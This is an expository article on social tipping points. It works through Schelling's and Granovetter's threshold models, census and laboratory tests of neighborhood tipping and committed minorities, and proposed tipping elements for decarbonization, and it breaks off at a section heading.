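# Social tipping points: threshold models of collective behavior and their evidence

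## The threshold models of Schelling and Granovetter, 1969 to 1978

A social tipping point is a level of participation beyond which a behavior spreads by itself, because each person who joins gives others a reason to join. Below that level the behavior stays rare or dies out. Researchers have applied the idea to riots, strikes, residential segregation and new technologies, and more recently to the shift away from fossil fuels. The economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed its best-known formal versions. Both wanted to explain how people with mild or mixed preferences can together produce an extreme outcome.

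Writers use the term "tipping point" loosely, and climate researchers now argue about how loosely. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), Abrams, Pereira and colleagues compared its uses across the natural and social sciences and settled on three defining properties: change reinforces itself, a small extra push at some threshold produces a large shift, and the new state persists after the push ends. Change counts as self-reinforcing if one unit of it, passed once around the feedback loop, produces at least one more unit. Persistence means that the system does not return to its old state on its own, though people may still reverse the change deliberately. The spread of smartphones does not meet the definition because Abrams and colleagues see no sharp threshold in it, although buyers reinforced one another and became locked in.

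### Schelling's two models of segregation

Schelling asked how much racial segregation in American cities could arise from the uncoordinated choices of individual households. He set aside organized discrimination and income differences, without claiming that they mattered less. He presented a first version of this analysis in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a memorandum for the research organization RAND, and the full treatment in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971).

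Schelling's spatial model can be run with pencil and paper. He wrote down 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order, standing for two kinds of people along a street. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbors, four on either side, to be of the same kind as them. At the start, 12 stars and 14 zeros are dissatisfied. Going from left to right, each dissatisfied person moves to the nearest spot that meets the demand. Each move changes both the neighborhood the person leaves and the one they enter, so some people who were content become dissatisfied, and others become content without moving. After the first round, eight people are newly dissatisfied. After the second, everyone is content, and the street consists of six solid blocks of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 people.

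On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbors are now of the same kind, although nobody asked for more than half. Thirty of the 70 people have no neighbor of the other kind. Strictly alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, but people moving one at a time from a random start do not reach that arrangement. On a board of 13 by 16 squares, some of them vacant, the same demand raised the average share of like neighbors from about half to about four-fifths. When Schelling tried people who wanted three like neighbors out of eight and did not care who the others were, like neighbors still made up just over 75%.

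In the second model, the bounded neighborhood, everyone inside a fixed boundary counts as a neighbor, and each person has an individual limit on the ratio of the other group to their own. Schelling's first example has 100 white people and 50 Black people who would like to live in the area. The most tolerant white person accepts two Black residents for every white one, the median accepts one, the least tolerant accepts none, and the rest lie on a straight line between them. If the *w* most tolerant white people live in the area, all of them are content with up to

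B = 2w(1 − w/100)

Fifty white residents accept up to 50 Black residents, 75 accept up to 37.5, and 90 accept only 18. The Black population has the same spread of tolerance, so *b* Black residents accept up to W = 2b(1 − b/50) white residents.

Suppose 25 white and 25 Black people live in the area. Everyone is content, but a mixture that satisfies its residents also attracts outsiders. The next white person in line would accept about one and a half Black residents per white resident, finds fewer than one, and moves in. The formula for W peaks at 25, when b is 25, so once 26 white people live in the area, any group of Black residents will include someone who is not content. The least tolerant Black resident leaves, which worsens the ratio for those who stay, so another leaves, and the process ends with all 100 white people inside and no Black residents. From other starting points, with Black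 residents arriving faster, it ends with only Black residents. Either result is stable, since a lone newcomer from the other group would face a ratio far beyond anyone's limit.

Schelling next showed that a mixture can be stable. He gave each group 100 people and let the most tolerant accept a ratio of five to one. In this case, 80 people from each group can live together. An 81st white person would accept at most 0.95 Black residents per white resident but would find 0.99, so stays out, and the same holds for an 81st Black person. The all-white and all-Black states are also stable, and reaching the mixture from either would require more than a quarter of the other group to move in together. With straight-line tolerance schedules and groups of equal size, a mixture can be stable only if the most tolerant people accept a ratio of at least three to one.

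More tolerance does not always produce a stable mixture, though. With 100 white people and only 50 Black people on the five-to-one schedule, so many white people move in that the Black residents leave. Capping the number of white residents at 40 allows a stable mixture of about 40 of each. The cap has the same effect as if the other 60 white people had no tolerance.

Schelling then applied the model to "neighborhood tipping". Morton Grodzins had written in 1957 that a tipping point existed for most white Americans, and had cited 20% Black residents as a common estimate for some Eastern cities. Schelling doubted that tipping had a single, clear point. Black families may begin to move in quickly at one ratio and white families to leave at another, and he could say which place to call the tipping point in only a few of his diagrams. He argued that if most white residents can accept 20%, tipping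 will tend to occur at some quite different figure, because it depends on the whole distribution of tolerances and on how many people are waiting to enter. Later tests using census data disagree with one another. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* reports tipping-like behavior in most cities at minority shares of 5% to 20%, while Easterly found that the model largely failed.

### Granovetter's crowd

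Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, extended Schelling's threshold for leaving a neighborhood to any choice between two alternatives whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others choose each. Examples include whether to join a riot, go on strike, adopt birth control, or walk out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. In a riot, for instance, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A person's threshold depends on the situation, so it can differ from one riot to the next. The review *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) treats Schelling's checkerboard as a spatial version of the same logic.

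Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else joins. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, even though the crowds differ only by 1 in one person's threshold.

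The general calculation is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share acting at time t. If 60% are acting now, the people who act in the next round are exactly those with thresholds of 60% or lower. Hence

r(t+1) = F[r(t)].

Participation reaches equilibrium when F(r) = r. On a graph with thresholds along the bottom, this is where the curve F meets the 45-degree line. While the curve lies above the line, more people are willing to act than are acting, so participation grows until the first crossing.

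Whether an equilibrium survives a disturbance depends on the slope of F at that point, as Fontanari (2026) explains in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*. Suppose a few extra people join. If the slope is below 1, they draw in fewer people than their own number, each later round is smaller still, and participation falls back to the equilibrium. If the slope is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and participation rises to the next crossing. An unstable equilibrium of this kind is the model's tipping point, and the slope serves as the feedback test that Abrams and colleagues propose.

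The uniform crowd is the borderline case between the two. When n people are acting, n + 1 people have thresholds of n or lower, so the curve stays exactly one person above the line until everyone is acting. Without the person whose threshold is 1, the curve meets the line at n = 1.

Granovetter wanted to know whether the sensitivity came from the unusual even spacing of thresholds. He modeled a crowd of 100 with normally distributed thresholds (a bell curve) averaging 25, and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds spread around the mean. People with thresholds below zero count as instigators. As the standard deviation increases, the equilibrium number of rioters rises slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Beyond that it declines, because more people have thresholds too high to reach.

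Iterating the equation from zero on either side of the jump shows how it happens.

| Round | Share acting, standard deviation 11 | Share acting, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| 7 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 16% |
| 9 | 1.7% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 11 | 1.7% | 94% |
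| 12 | 1.7% | nearly 100% |

At a standard deviation of 11, the curve crosses the line at just below 2%, near 12%, and near 100%. A crowd that starts from nothing stops at the lowest crossing. The crossing near 12% is the tipping point, and if some accident got 13 people rioting, nearly everyone would follow. At a standard deviation of 13, the two lower crossings disappear. The curve still passes close to the line, so participation grows by little more than a percentage point per round before it accelerates. Somebody watching rounds three to five would have little reason to expect the surge in rounds nine to eleven.

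In the same example, a riot can persist after the spread of thresholds narrows. If the crowd reaches 100% participation at a standard deviation of 13 and the standard deviation then falls back to 11, the riot continues because nearly everyone's threshold is still far below 100%. A crowd with the same distribution of thresholds that started from nothing would never have passed 2%.

The spread of thresholds is hard to change on purpose. The number of instigators is easier to imagine changing, and Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations*, calculated its effect in a very large population. In one of their cases, the other people's thresholds cluster symmetrically around one half, with F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. If 10% of the population are instigators, participation stalls near 17%. At one-ninth, or 11.1%, it stalls at 25%. With any more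 instigators than that, everybody joins.

Granovetter also considered how chance affects who joins a crowd. If exactly 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, a crowd of 100 with exactly that mix would all riot. But if crowds of 100 gather at random, the probability that one contains no instigator is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 0.37, and the probability that it contains one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1% is 0.14. So just over half of all crowds end with no rioter or one. Two cities with the same mix of thresholds, or one city on two evenings, can have very different riots purely by chance.

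When thresholds are drawn evenly at random, a single guaranteed instigator brings out only a small share of the group on average. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, calculates this share as about √(π/2N) for a group of N people, which is 12.5% for a group of 100. The entire group joins with probability 1/N, or 1% for a group of 100. Fontanari separates two requirements, that enough people have low thresholds and that those thresholds leave no gap. Even if n potential recruits all have thresholds low enough for the cascade to reach eventually, the probability of an unbroken chain is only (n+1)ⁿ⁻¹/nⁿ, about 2.7% for 100 recruits.

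Friendships can also change the outcome. Granovetter supposed that a friend counts for twice as much as a stranger. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people rioting, which is too few for that person to join. If 15 of the person's 20 friends are among the 48, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In simulations of the uniform crowd, a single rioter was the most common outcome under most of the friendship patterns Granovetter's group tried.

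Granovetter therefore concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Nearly everyone in a quiet crowd may want to act, and a riot may include many people who would never have started one. His examples show that this is possible, but how often real groups are close enough to a jump for it to matter is an empirical question.

### Randomness in individual choice

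In Granovetter's model, chance can affect which thresholds a group contains, but each person follows their own threshold exactly. Someone with a threshold of 30 never acts when participation is at 29 and always acts when it is at 30. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this rule in a simulation by giving each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly with participation and reaches one half at the threshold. On average, the simulated people departed from the strict rule about 3% of the time. They could also drop out after joining.

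Small individual errors in following thresholds made crowds easier to predict at the critical setting, where thresholds had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 crowds of 100 people. When people followed their thresholds strictly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed, so participation varied between crowds with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. With small errors, every crowd ended at or near full participation within 25 rounds. A cascade that has stalled at a gap in the thresholds needs only one person to act before their threshold is reached, and over many rounds somebody does. Errors also cause some people to drop out, but they soon return when the average threshold is low.

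The same mechanism can start a cascade in a group that has no instigator, because someone with a low but positive threshold eventually acts by chance. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation and suggest that it may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union, though their simulation does not test this.

Granovetter's warning against inferring preferences from outcomes still holds, and Macy and Evtushenko endorse it. Their simulation weakens the claim that one missing person can decide the outcome in large groups near the jump. This correction depends on group size and time. Participation spread to everyone in groups of 1,000 within 10 rounds, but in groups of 10 the errors made little difference even after 100 rounds. A crowd that disperses early may not last the 25 rounds. The error rate is also an assumption of the simulation and isn't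 based on an estimate from behavior.

### Thresholds without measurements

Neither Schelling nor Granovetter measured thresholds in a real crowd or neighborhood. Schelling chose his tolerance schedules for illustration and wrote that realistic ones could not be discovered for an unnamed area. He did cite a neighborhood of about 700 houses where the third sale to a Black family, in 1955, convinced residents that the area would become mixed. A year later Black families had bought 40 houses, and within another two years they made up more than half of the neighborhood. This outcome fits more than one set of thresholds. It also suggests that people reacted to what they expected as well as to what they saw, which Schelling discussed but left out of the formal model. Granovetter chose a normal distribution of thresholds because he had no evidence for any other shape.

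Thresholds are hard to measure because a threshold is a disposition that shows only when the person acts. Granovetter proposed inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt something, so if 12 villagers adopted before you, your threshold is 12. He admitted that this is circular unless the thresholds can be predicted from something else, such as age or education. David Dozier had tried this in a 1977 dissertation, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated the link between personal characteristics and thresholds in 18 villages and used it to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than standard methods where the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse where they explained less than half. Granovetter still advised caution because some of the characteristics could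 not have been measured before the women made their choices.

Inferring thresholds from the order of adoption has another problem. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber in which people on a street put up their umbrellas at the same time when a shower begins. They are responding to the rain and hardly at all to one another. But if some were a few seconds slower than others, an observer who looked only at the order would assign each of them a threshold.

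## Tests in neighborhoods and laboratory groups, 2008 to 2026

### A break in the census data

If neighborhoods tip, two similar neighborhoods on either side of the tipping point should have very different futures. The economists David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for this difference in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), using census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in more than 100 American metropolitan areas. For each decade from 1970 to 2000, they compared a tract's initial minority share (everyone who was nonwhite or Hispanic) with the change in its white population over the decade, as a percentage of the tract's initial population.

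They estimated a separate tipping point for each city in each decade. One method tested minority shares up to 50% and chose the one at which a single step best fitted the data. Their preferred method looked for the share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. Tracts below that share gained white residents faster than average, while tracts above it gained them more slowly or lost them. Because such a search can find an apparent break in data that has none, they searched in a random two-thirds of each city's tracts and measured the size of the break in the remaining third.

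In Chicago, the estimated tipping point for the 1970s was a minority share of 5.7%. Tracts just below it gained white residents on average, while tracts just above it lost many. Across all the cities, white population growth dropped at the tipping point by about 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s, after adjustments for income, unemployment and housing. The tipping points, mostly between 5% and 20%, were higher in cities where white residents held more tolerant racial attitudes. Some cities did not fit this pattern. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, for example, white population growth varied smoothly with the minority share.

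In Schelling's bounded-neighborhood model, an unstable mixture can tip toward either group. Card, Mas and Rothstein tested this in *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?* (2008) by following census tracts for 30 years from 1970. Tracts that started above the tipping point moved toward high minority shares, while those that started below it were more stable and attracted both white and minority residents. Tipping therefore seems to run in only one direction, and a mixed neighborhood can last if its minority share stays low enough. In 1950, however, the estimated tipping point in Chicago, Cleveland and Detroit was close to zero, which left little room for stable mixed neighborhoods.

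Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census database and found almost no tipping. He fitted one smooth curve to the change in white share between 1970 and 2000 in about 41,000 tracts. Under Schelling's model, the whitest tracts should have stayed white while tracts past the tipping point changed quickly, but white share fell substantially in the whitest tracts. When Easterly let the curve shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point.

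Part of the disagreement comes from how change is measured. Fitting a smooth curve blurs a local jump, and a tract's white share can move less than its white population when new construction changes the total. In the 1990s, the break that Card, Mas and Rothstein measured was 7.3 points in white population but only 3.4 points in minority share. Easterly also argued that the tipping model requires a local jump, but that finding one does not confirm the model, because it also predicts what happens in neighborhoods far from the jump.

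### White exit or white entry

*Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) suggests that much of the jump has a different cause. It re-examines the 1970s Chicago data, plotting tracts individually instead of averaging them. Above 5.7%, most tracts lost white residents, as the model predicts. Below 5.7%, where the model predicts little change, some tracts lost nearly all their white residents and others grew by more than 300%. The fast-growing tracts were mostly thinly populated suburbs. Comparing tracts on either side of 5.7% therefore meant comparing city neighborhoods that white people were leaving with new suburbs they were moving into.

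Davis and colleagues then split the tracts of all the metropolitan areas into three groups: suburbs, urban tracts near a minority cluster, and urban tracts far from one. A cluster is a set of adjoining tracts that all have the same largest racial group.

| Type of tract | Measured break in white population growth |
|---|---|
| Suburbs | Large in the 1970s and 1980s, caused by white people moving in |
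| Urban, near a minority cluster | About 5 points on average over the three decades |
| Urban, far from a minority cluster | Indistinguishable from zero in the 1970s and 1980s, small in the 1990s |

Urban tracts far from a cluster are the clearest test of the bounded-neighborhood model, because little besides their own composition should affect them. The size of the break was also a poor guide to where neighborhoods changed most. In the 1970s, urban tracts near a cluster were more than six times as likely as suburban tracts to have a white exit of 25 percentage points or more, but their measured break was only half as large.

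Card, Mas and Rothstein rejected the idea that the outward growth of existing minority areas could explain their results, because the breaks were, if anything, largest far from those areas. Davis and colleagues offer a better explanation of that pattern, which is that white newcomers were settling in remote suburbs. Race still mattered, because the newcomers were avoiding places near minority residents, but their arrival in these suburbs was not a cascade of departures.

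The small break near clusters is consistent with some tipping. The concentration of change at cluster edges fits Schelling's checkerboard better than his bounded neighborhood, because people on the checkerboard also care who lives just beyond their own block. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this is not causal. Families choose where to live, and researchers cannot randomly assign minority shares to neighborhoods.

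### The naming-game experiment

In a laboratory group, researchers can set the size of a minority. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. The groups played a naming game. In each round, the computer paired players at random and showed both the same photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. If the names matched, each player earned 10 cents. If not, each lost 10 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw the name their partner had typed. They did not know how many people were in the group, and they earned nothing for reaching a group-wide agreement.

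Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates, who in most groups had stayed silent until then, all began typing a different name and kept to it until the end. They were the committed minority, and the other players could not identify them. The new name was an ordinary one, such as "Mary", that had often become the convention in earlier games.

The minority failed in all five groups where it made up less than 25%. On average, 6% of the other players in these groups were using the new name by the final round, and people who tried it eventually went back to the old one. In the five groups with larger minorities, 72% to 100% of the other players switched when the minority was 25% to 27%, and all of them switched when it was 31%. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more person than the failed one.

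The experiment had only ten groups, but the five with the largest minorities had the five best results. If the size of the minority made no difference, this would happen only once in 252 experiments. Because Centola and colleagues chose the sizes, they can also conclude that the minority caused the change, which is not possible from the census studies. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the results are consistent with a critical mass anywhere between the two.

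### How a quarter can win over the rest

When a quarter of the group uses the new name and everybody else uses the old one, players earn an average of 5 cents a round with the old name and lose 5 cents with the new one, so it is not obvious why anyone would switch. Centola and colleagues explain the switching with a model in which each ordinary player remembers only the last 12 names that partners used and plays the most common one. The team estimated the number 12 before running this experiment, using choices from earlier games on the same website.

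By chance, some players meet far more committed partners than others. The probability that at least 7 of a player's last 12 partners were committed is 0.4% if the minority is 20% of the group and 1.4% if it is 25%. A six-to-six tie is more likely, at 1.6% with the 20% minority and 4.0% with the 25% minority. If half of the tied players also switch, the share of ordinary players using the new name is 1.2% with the smaller minority and 3.4% with the larger.

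These few players matter because their partners cannot tell them from committed ones. Each puts the new name into other people's memories and makes a majority for it more likely. Let *c* be the committed share of the group and *x* the share of all plays that use the new name. Let g(x) be the probability that a memory of 12 plays favors the new name, with ties split evenly. Once everybody's memory has turned over, the new share is

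x(next) = c + (1 − c) · g(x)

With a 20% minority, the new name's share of plays rises from 20% to 20.9%, then to 21.2%, and stops near 21.3%. With a 25% minority, it rises from 25% to 27.6%, then to 29.0% and 30.1%. Growth then slows to less than one percentage point per turnover, but the share still reaches 36% after ten turnovers, 59% after 15 and 99% after 17. This is Granovetter's calculation with a different curve, and the slow stretch resembles the one in his crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.

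The two outcomes separate at a committed share of 24.2%. Centola and colleagues' simulations of large groups gave the same figure, although the main article reports 24.3%. The human groups were much smaller and played for only about 45 rounds on average, so chance had more influence. In simulations of small groups over short periods, the change from failure to success could come at any committed share between 20% and 30%.

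The memory rule correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices, but where the old convention survived, predicting that everyone would keep using it would also have been right most of the time. The stronger evidence for the model is that it placed the tipping point near 25% in advance.

### Memory, loyalty and time

In Centola and colleagues' model, the critical mass depends on how many past interactions people remember, so they did not expect 25% to hold for every convention. It is just over 10% for people who remember four interactions and 40% for people who remember 100. A long memory protects the old convention because meeting several partners committed to the new one in a row, by chance, has less effect on what a person does next.

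The critical mass also depends on people's loyalty to the old convention. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, but people often care about the customs they follow. Centola and colleagues reported that a bias toward the established convention would require only a marginally larger minority, but this cannot be true of a strong bias. Suppose people value a match on the old name twice as much as a match on the new one. A player then switches only when the new name fills more than 8 of the 12 remembered plays, and the same calculation puts the critical mass at about 43%. If people instead value a match on the new name twice as much, the critical mass falls to just under 10%, which agrees with the simulations.

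The result also depends on how long the group plays. In the memory model, even a small minority would win given unlimited time, because enough players would eventually have an unlikely run of committed partners. Below the tipping point, this takes so long that the old convention is stable in practice.

Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found something similar in simulated networks where committed agents moved among the others. In many of their setups, the committed minority always won if the simulation ran for long enough, so they studied how long this took. Movement by the committed agents shortened that time the most. The simulation did not test whether people behave this way, but it shows why an estimate of critical mass needs to specify a time period.

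### The 25% figure in later research

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) pooled 86 results from 13 papers on how behavior spreads through groups. The average tipping point was 24% in models and 27% in empirical studies, and tipping was possible anywhere from 10% to 43%. These averages cover only the 59 results in which the new behavior ended up with a majority. Including the others lowered the average to 21%. Only 36% of the empirical tipping events came at or below 25%, so a quarter of a group would usually have fallen short of the tipping point that the review identified.

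The review offers only limited support for the 2018 experiment because that experiment is one of its 13 papers, so the review is not an independent check. Everall and colleagues also used a different measure, the level of adoption at which growth accelerates most. Their measure counts everyone who has adopted, whereas the 25% in the naming game counts only the committed players.

Another problem is that their measure would produce an average roughly in the low twenties even if nothing tipped. A behavior that passes from person to person on contact, with no threshold, follows a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve. Growth on that curve always accelerates most at 21% of the final level, however fast the behavior spreads. Everall and colleagues themselves ask for a better theoretical justification of the measure and warn that a common critical mass is not guaranteed.

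Andreoni and colleagues (2021) tested what moves the tipping point in groups of 10 to 20 people. According to Everall and colleagues, the experimenters shifted it by changing the penalty for failing to match other players or the personal benefit of change. Shymanski and colleagues summarize the result as evidence that measurable features of a population can predict where its tipping point lies. This is more useful than a single percentage because researchers can measure those features before a change begins.

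Group identity can stop a change from spreading. Ehret and colleagues (2022) used online groups of 35 people to study group identity and the payoffs for switching. Everall and colleagues cite this study as evidence that when a behavior is closely tied to a group's identity, change may not spread further by itself, even after an outside program has targeted some members. The naming game did not test this effect, since no player belonged to a group known for using a particular name.

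A program's success also depends on whom it tries to convert first. Efferson and colleagues (2020) found in simulated populations of 100 and 500 that targeting people with moderate thresholds can work better than targeting those most eager to change, who would probably have changed early anyway. If the program is certain to convert everyone it targets, starting with the most resistant people can do more than relying on a cascade to reach them.

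A field experiment by Airoldi and Christakis (2024) covered 24,702 people in Honduran villages. According to Everall and colleagues, adoption of some behaviors rose sharply when the program targeted 20% to 30% of the population. Other health behaviors followed different patterns. The people targeted could ignore the advice, unlike confederates instructed never to give in.

Researchers have also begun to ask people for their thresholds, which Schelling and Granovetter had to assume. Janas and colleagues (2024) asked 4,086 people in the United States what share of others would have to support affirmative action before they would support it themselves, with payments designed to encourage truthful answers. Everall and colleagues, who reproduce the results, point out that many people gave extreme answers, meaning they would support or oppose the policy whatever others did. A cascade on a question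 like this can therefore recruit only people whose thresholds fall between those extremes.

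## Tipping points proposed for decarbonization, 2020 to 2026

Limiting global warming to 1.5 °C requires the world to reach net zero by about 2050, removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits. In *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth’s climate by 2050*, Otto, Donges and colleagues (2020) asked which small interventions could start social changes fast enough to meet that date. Emissions were still rising by up to 2% a year and needed to fall by 7% a year or more, far faster than they fell during the Second World War or the collapse of communism. Cutting emissions by 7% a year would halve them in just under ten years but leave 11% after 30, so reaching net zero would require faster cuts or stronger carbon sinks, such as forests.

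### Criteria and survey

Otto and colleagues defined a "social tipping element" as a part of society that meets two criteria. First, it has a control parameter, which is a single measure of the forces acting on it, and this parameter has a critical threshold beyond which a small further change transforms emissions. Second, researchers can identify a human action, a "social tipping intervention", that would push the parameter past the threshold. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's version of the threshold model, for example, the control parameter is the share of instigators and its threshold is one-ninth.

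The team added time limits of about 15 years to trigger the change and about 30 years to see its effect on the whole system. Interventions also had to be compatible with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, because abrupt social change has often come with unrest, war or collapse.

To find candidates, the team sent an online survey to more than 1,000 experts on climate and sustainability. The 133 who completed it made 207 suggestions, which the team sorted into 12 groups. Seventeen invited experts chose the top candidates at a workshop, and the team then searched the literature for evidence about them. The team described its samples as small and nonrepresentative, with too many researchers and too many people from the Global North.

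The search ended with six elements.

| Element | Proposed intervention | Condition for tipping | Estimated time to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy production and storage | Shift subsidies away from fossil fuels; generate power locally | Fossil-free energy becomes cheaper than fossil energy | 10 to 20 years for subsidies, under 10 for local power |
| Human settlements | Build carbon-neutral cities | Fossil-free technology becomes the first choice for new projects | About 10 years |
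| Financial markets | Sell investments in fossil fuels | Fossil-fuel assets lose value rapidly compared with similar investments | Possibly hours |
| Norms and values | Expose the moral implications of fossil fuels | Most opinion leaders accept those implications and press their peers to act | 30 to 40 years |
| Education | Teach climate change and engage students | The subject enters the main curriculum | 10 to 20 years |
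| Information | Disclose emissions | Most products and services show their emissions | A few years |

The list includes education, which received five suggestions in the survey, but omits the enforcement of climate policy, which received the most, with 42. The threshold recorded for climate policy was the elimination of fossil fuels from most sectors, which is itself the goal of decarbonization.

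Some of the conditions in the table have a milder form of the same problem, because they require a practice to already be normal among the people concerned. In Granovetter's model, the tipping point can come much earlier, at about 12% participation in one of his crowds. Most opinion leaders might well agree before emissions fall, but their agreement does not show at what point the moral view begins to spread by itself.

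The estimate for norms also exceeds the 15-year limit. Otto and colleagues answered that the change was already under way, 30 years after the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They cited school strikes and "flight shaming" as signs, but called the evidence from protests anecdotal.

The experts mostly described thresholds in words. They also rated, from 1 (very uncertain) to 6 (very confident), their confidence that each kind of tipping would happen and contribute substantially to decarbonization by 2050. Average ratings ranged from 2.3 for population control to 4 for a mixed group of technologies that included teleworking and artificial meat. The six chosen elements scored between 3 ("rather uncertain") and 3.8 (just below "rather confident").

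Otto and colleagues cite Richard Koch's business book *The 80/20 Principle*, rather than their survey results, for the general claim that a market or population share of 17% to 20% can be enough for tipping. They also cite the naming-game result of about 25% and a simulation in which 9% of investors could tip the financial system. These figures do not corroborate one another, since the first is the share of people who have adopted something, the second is the share who never change their position, and the third depends on the rules of a simulated market.

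### Energy prices and the feedback from deployment

Energy production has the clearest threshold of the six. Once fossil-free energy gives a better return than fossil fuels, investors have a reason to choose it without a subsidy. Each new installation gives manufacturers more experience and a larger market, which lowers the price for the next buyer. Otto and colleagues report that the cost of solar modules had fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total installed capacity since the 1970s, and that policies to enlarge the market played the key role in this decline.

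A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to the formula

C = C₀ · (Q/Q₀)^(−0.32)

where C₀ and Q₀ are the starting cost and capacity. Suppose solar power starts at twice the price of its fossil competitor, whose price stays the same. If all the costs of solar power fall at the same rate as module costs, capacity must grow almost ninefold before the prices meet. Subsidies can cover the difference until then.

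Under this formula, cost falls by the same proportion with each doubling of capacity before and after the prices meet, so a tipping point would have to come from how buyers respond. A 1% increase in capacity lowers cost by 0.32%. To pass the feedback test of Abrams and colleagues, the resulting price cut would have to lead buyers to add at least another 1% of capacity. Each 1% cut in price would therefore have to raise total capacity by about 3%.

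Buyers could respond strongly enough to cause tipping if many projects broke even at nearly the same price. If differences in sunshine, borrowing costs and local fuel prices spread break-even prices widely, capacity would grow steadily as costs fell, without tipping. In Granovetter's model, crowd behavior similarly depends on the spread of individual thresholds.

In 2020, Otto and colleagues wrote that renewables were about to reach the price threshold, although they were already the cheapest source of energy in many regions. This suggests a series of local thresholds crossed at different times. The price comparison also leaves out the cost of adapting power grids to supplies that vary with the weather. If that cost rises as solar and wind power expand, it can weaken the feedback.

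The proposed intervention is also not obviously small. Governments spent an estimated $312 billion on fossil-fuel subsidies in 2009, compared with $57 billion on renewables, and fossil fuels still received more than twice as much as renewables in 2015. One estimate cited in the article is that ending fossil-fuel subsidies worldwide would lower annual carbon emissions by 4.4%; another is 21%. Even a 21% reduction would not show tipping, because a large policy can have a large direct effect. Tipping would require emissions to keep falling afterward because the first reductions had made further ones easier or cheaper.

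Otto and colleagues used Germany's feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price to producers of renewable power, as their example of a small intervention with a big effect. They also wrote that the country's energy transition had faded because public and political support did not last. Solar panels can stay cheap after the end of a policy that helped lower their price, but the growth of solar power in one country may still depend on continued support.

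Abrams and colleagues describe several possible feedbacks in the adoption of electric cars. More cars on the road create demand for charging stations, which make the cars more practical for the next buyers. Higher sales also lead manufacturers to invest in better models and make batteries cheaper, and the cars seem less risky to people who see them in use.

However, the only evidence of a threshold in their comparison of systems is an S-shaped adoption curve. This is weak evidence because adoption can follow such a curve without a threshold. The curve alone also cannot explain why they count electric cars as a case of tipping but not smartphones. A better test would compare otherwise similar places that reached price parity at different times. If a threshold exists, growth should accelerate soon after each place crosses it, and sales should hold up when incentives end.

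### Evidence for the other elements

Most of the emission reductions reported for the other elements are direct effects on the people or organizations that took part. An education campaign in five Italian cities cut emissions by 7% to 30% among 247 families over two years. Communities with zero-emission plans cut their emissions per person by 32% in 14 years. Neither result shows the spread to people outside the program that a tipping element would require.

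The financial example is weaker still. In a model of a large Canadian university's investments, moving money out of polluting sectors cut the emissions associated with its portfolio by up to 26%. But if another investor buys the shares, the companies can keep emitting as much as before. A tipping point would require sales to lower the value of fossil-fuel companies enough that other investors also sold. Funds worth $5.2 trillion had committed to divesting by 2016, twice as much as just over a year earlier, but this growth does not show whether one fund's decision caused another's.

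Otto and colleagues relied on the abolition of the slave trade as their evidence on norms. They date the English movement from 1772, and Britain abolished the trade in 1807. International trafficking began to fall only around the middle of the 19th century, but 71% fewer enslaved people were landed in the 1850s than in the 1840s. This sharp fall came after about 80 years of campaigning and legislation, so it is hard to attribute to a small intervention. A similar delay would also be far too long to meet a 2050 target.

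### Who starts the change

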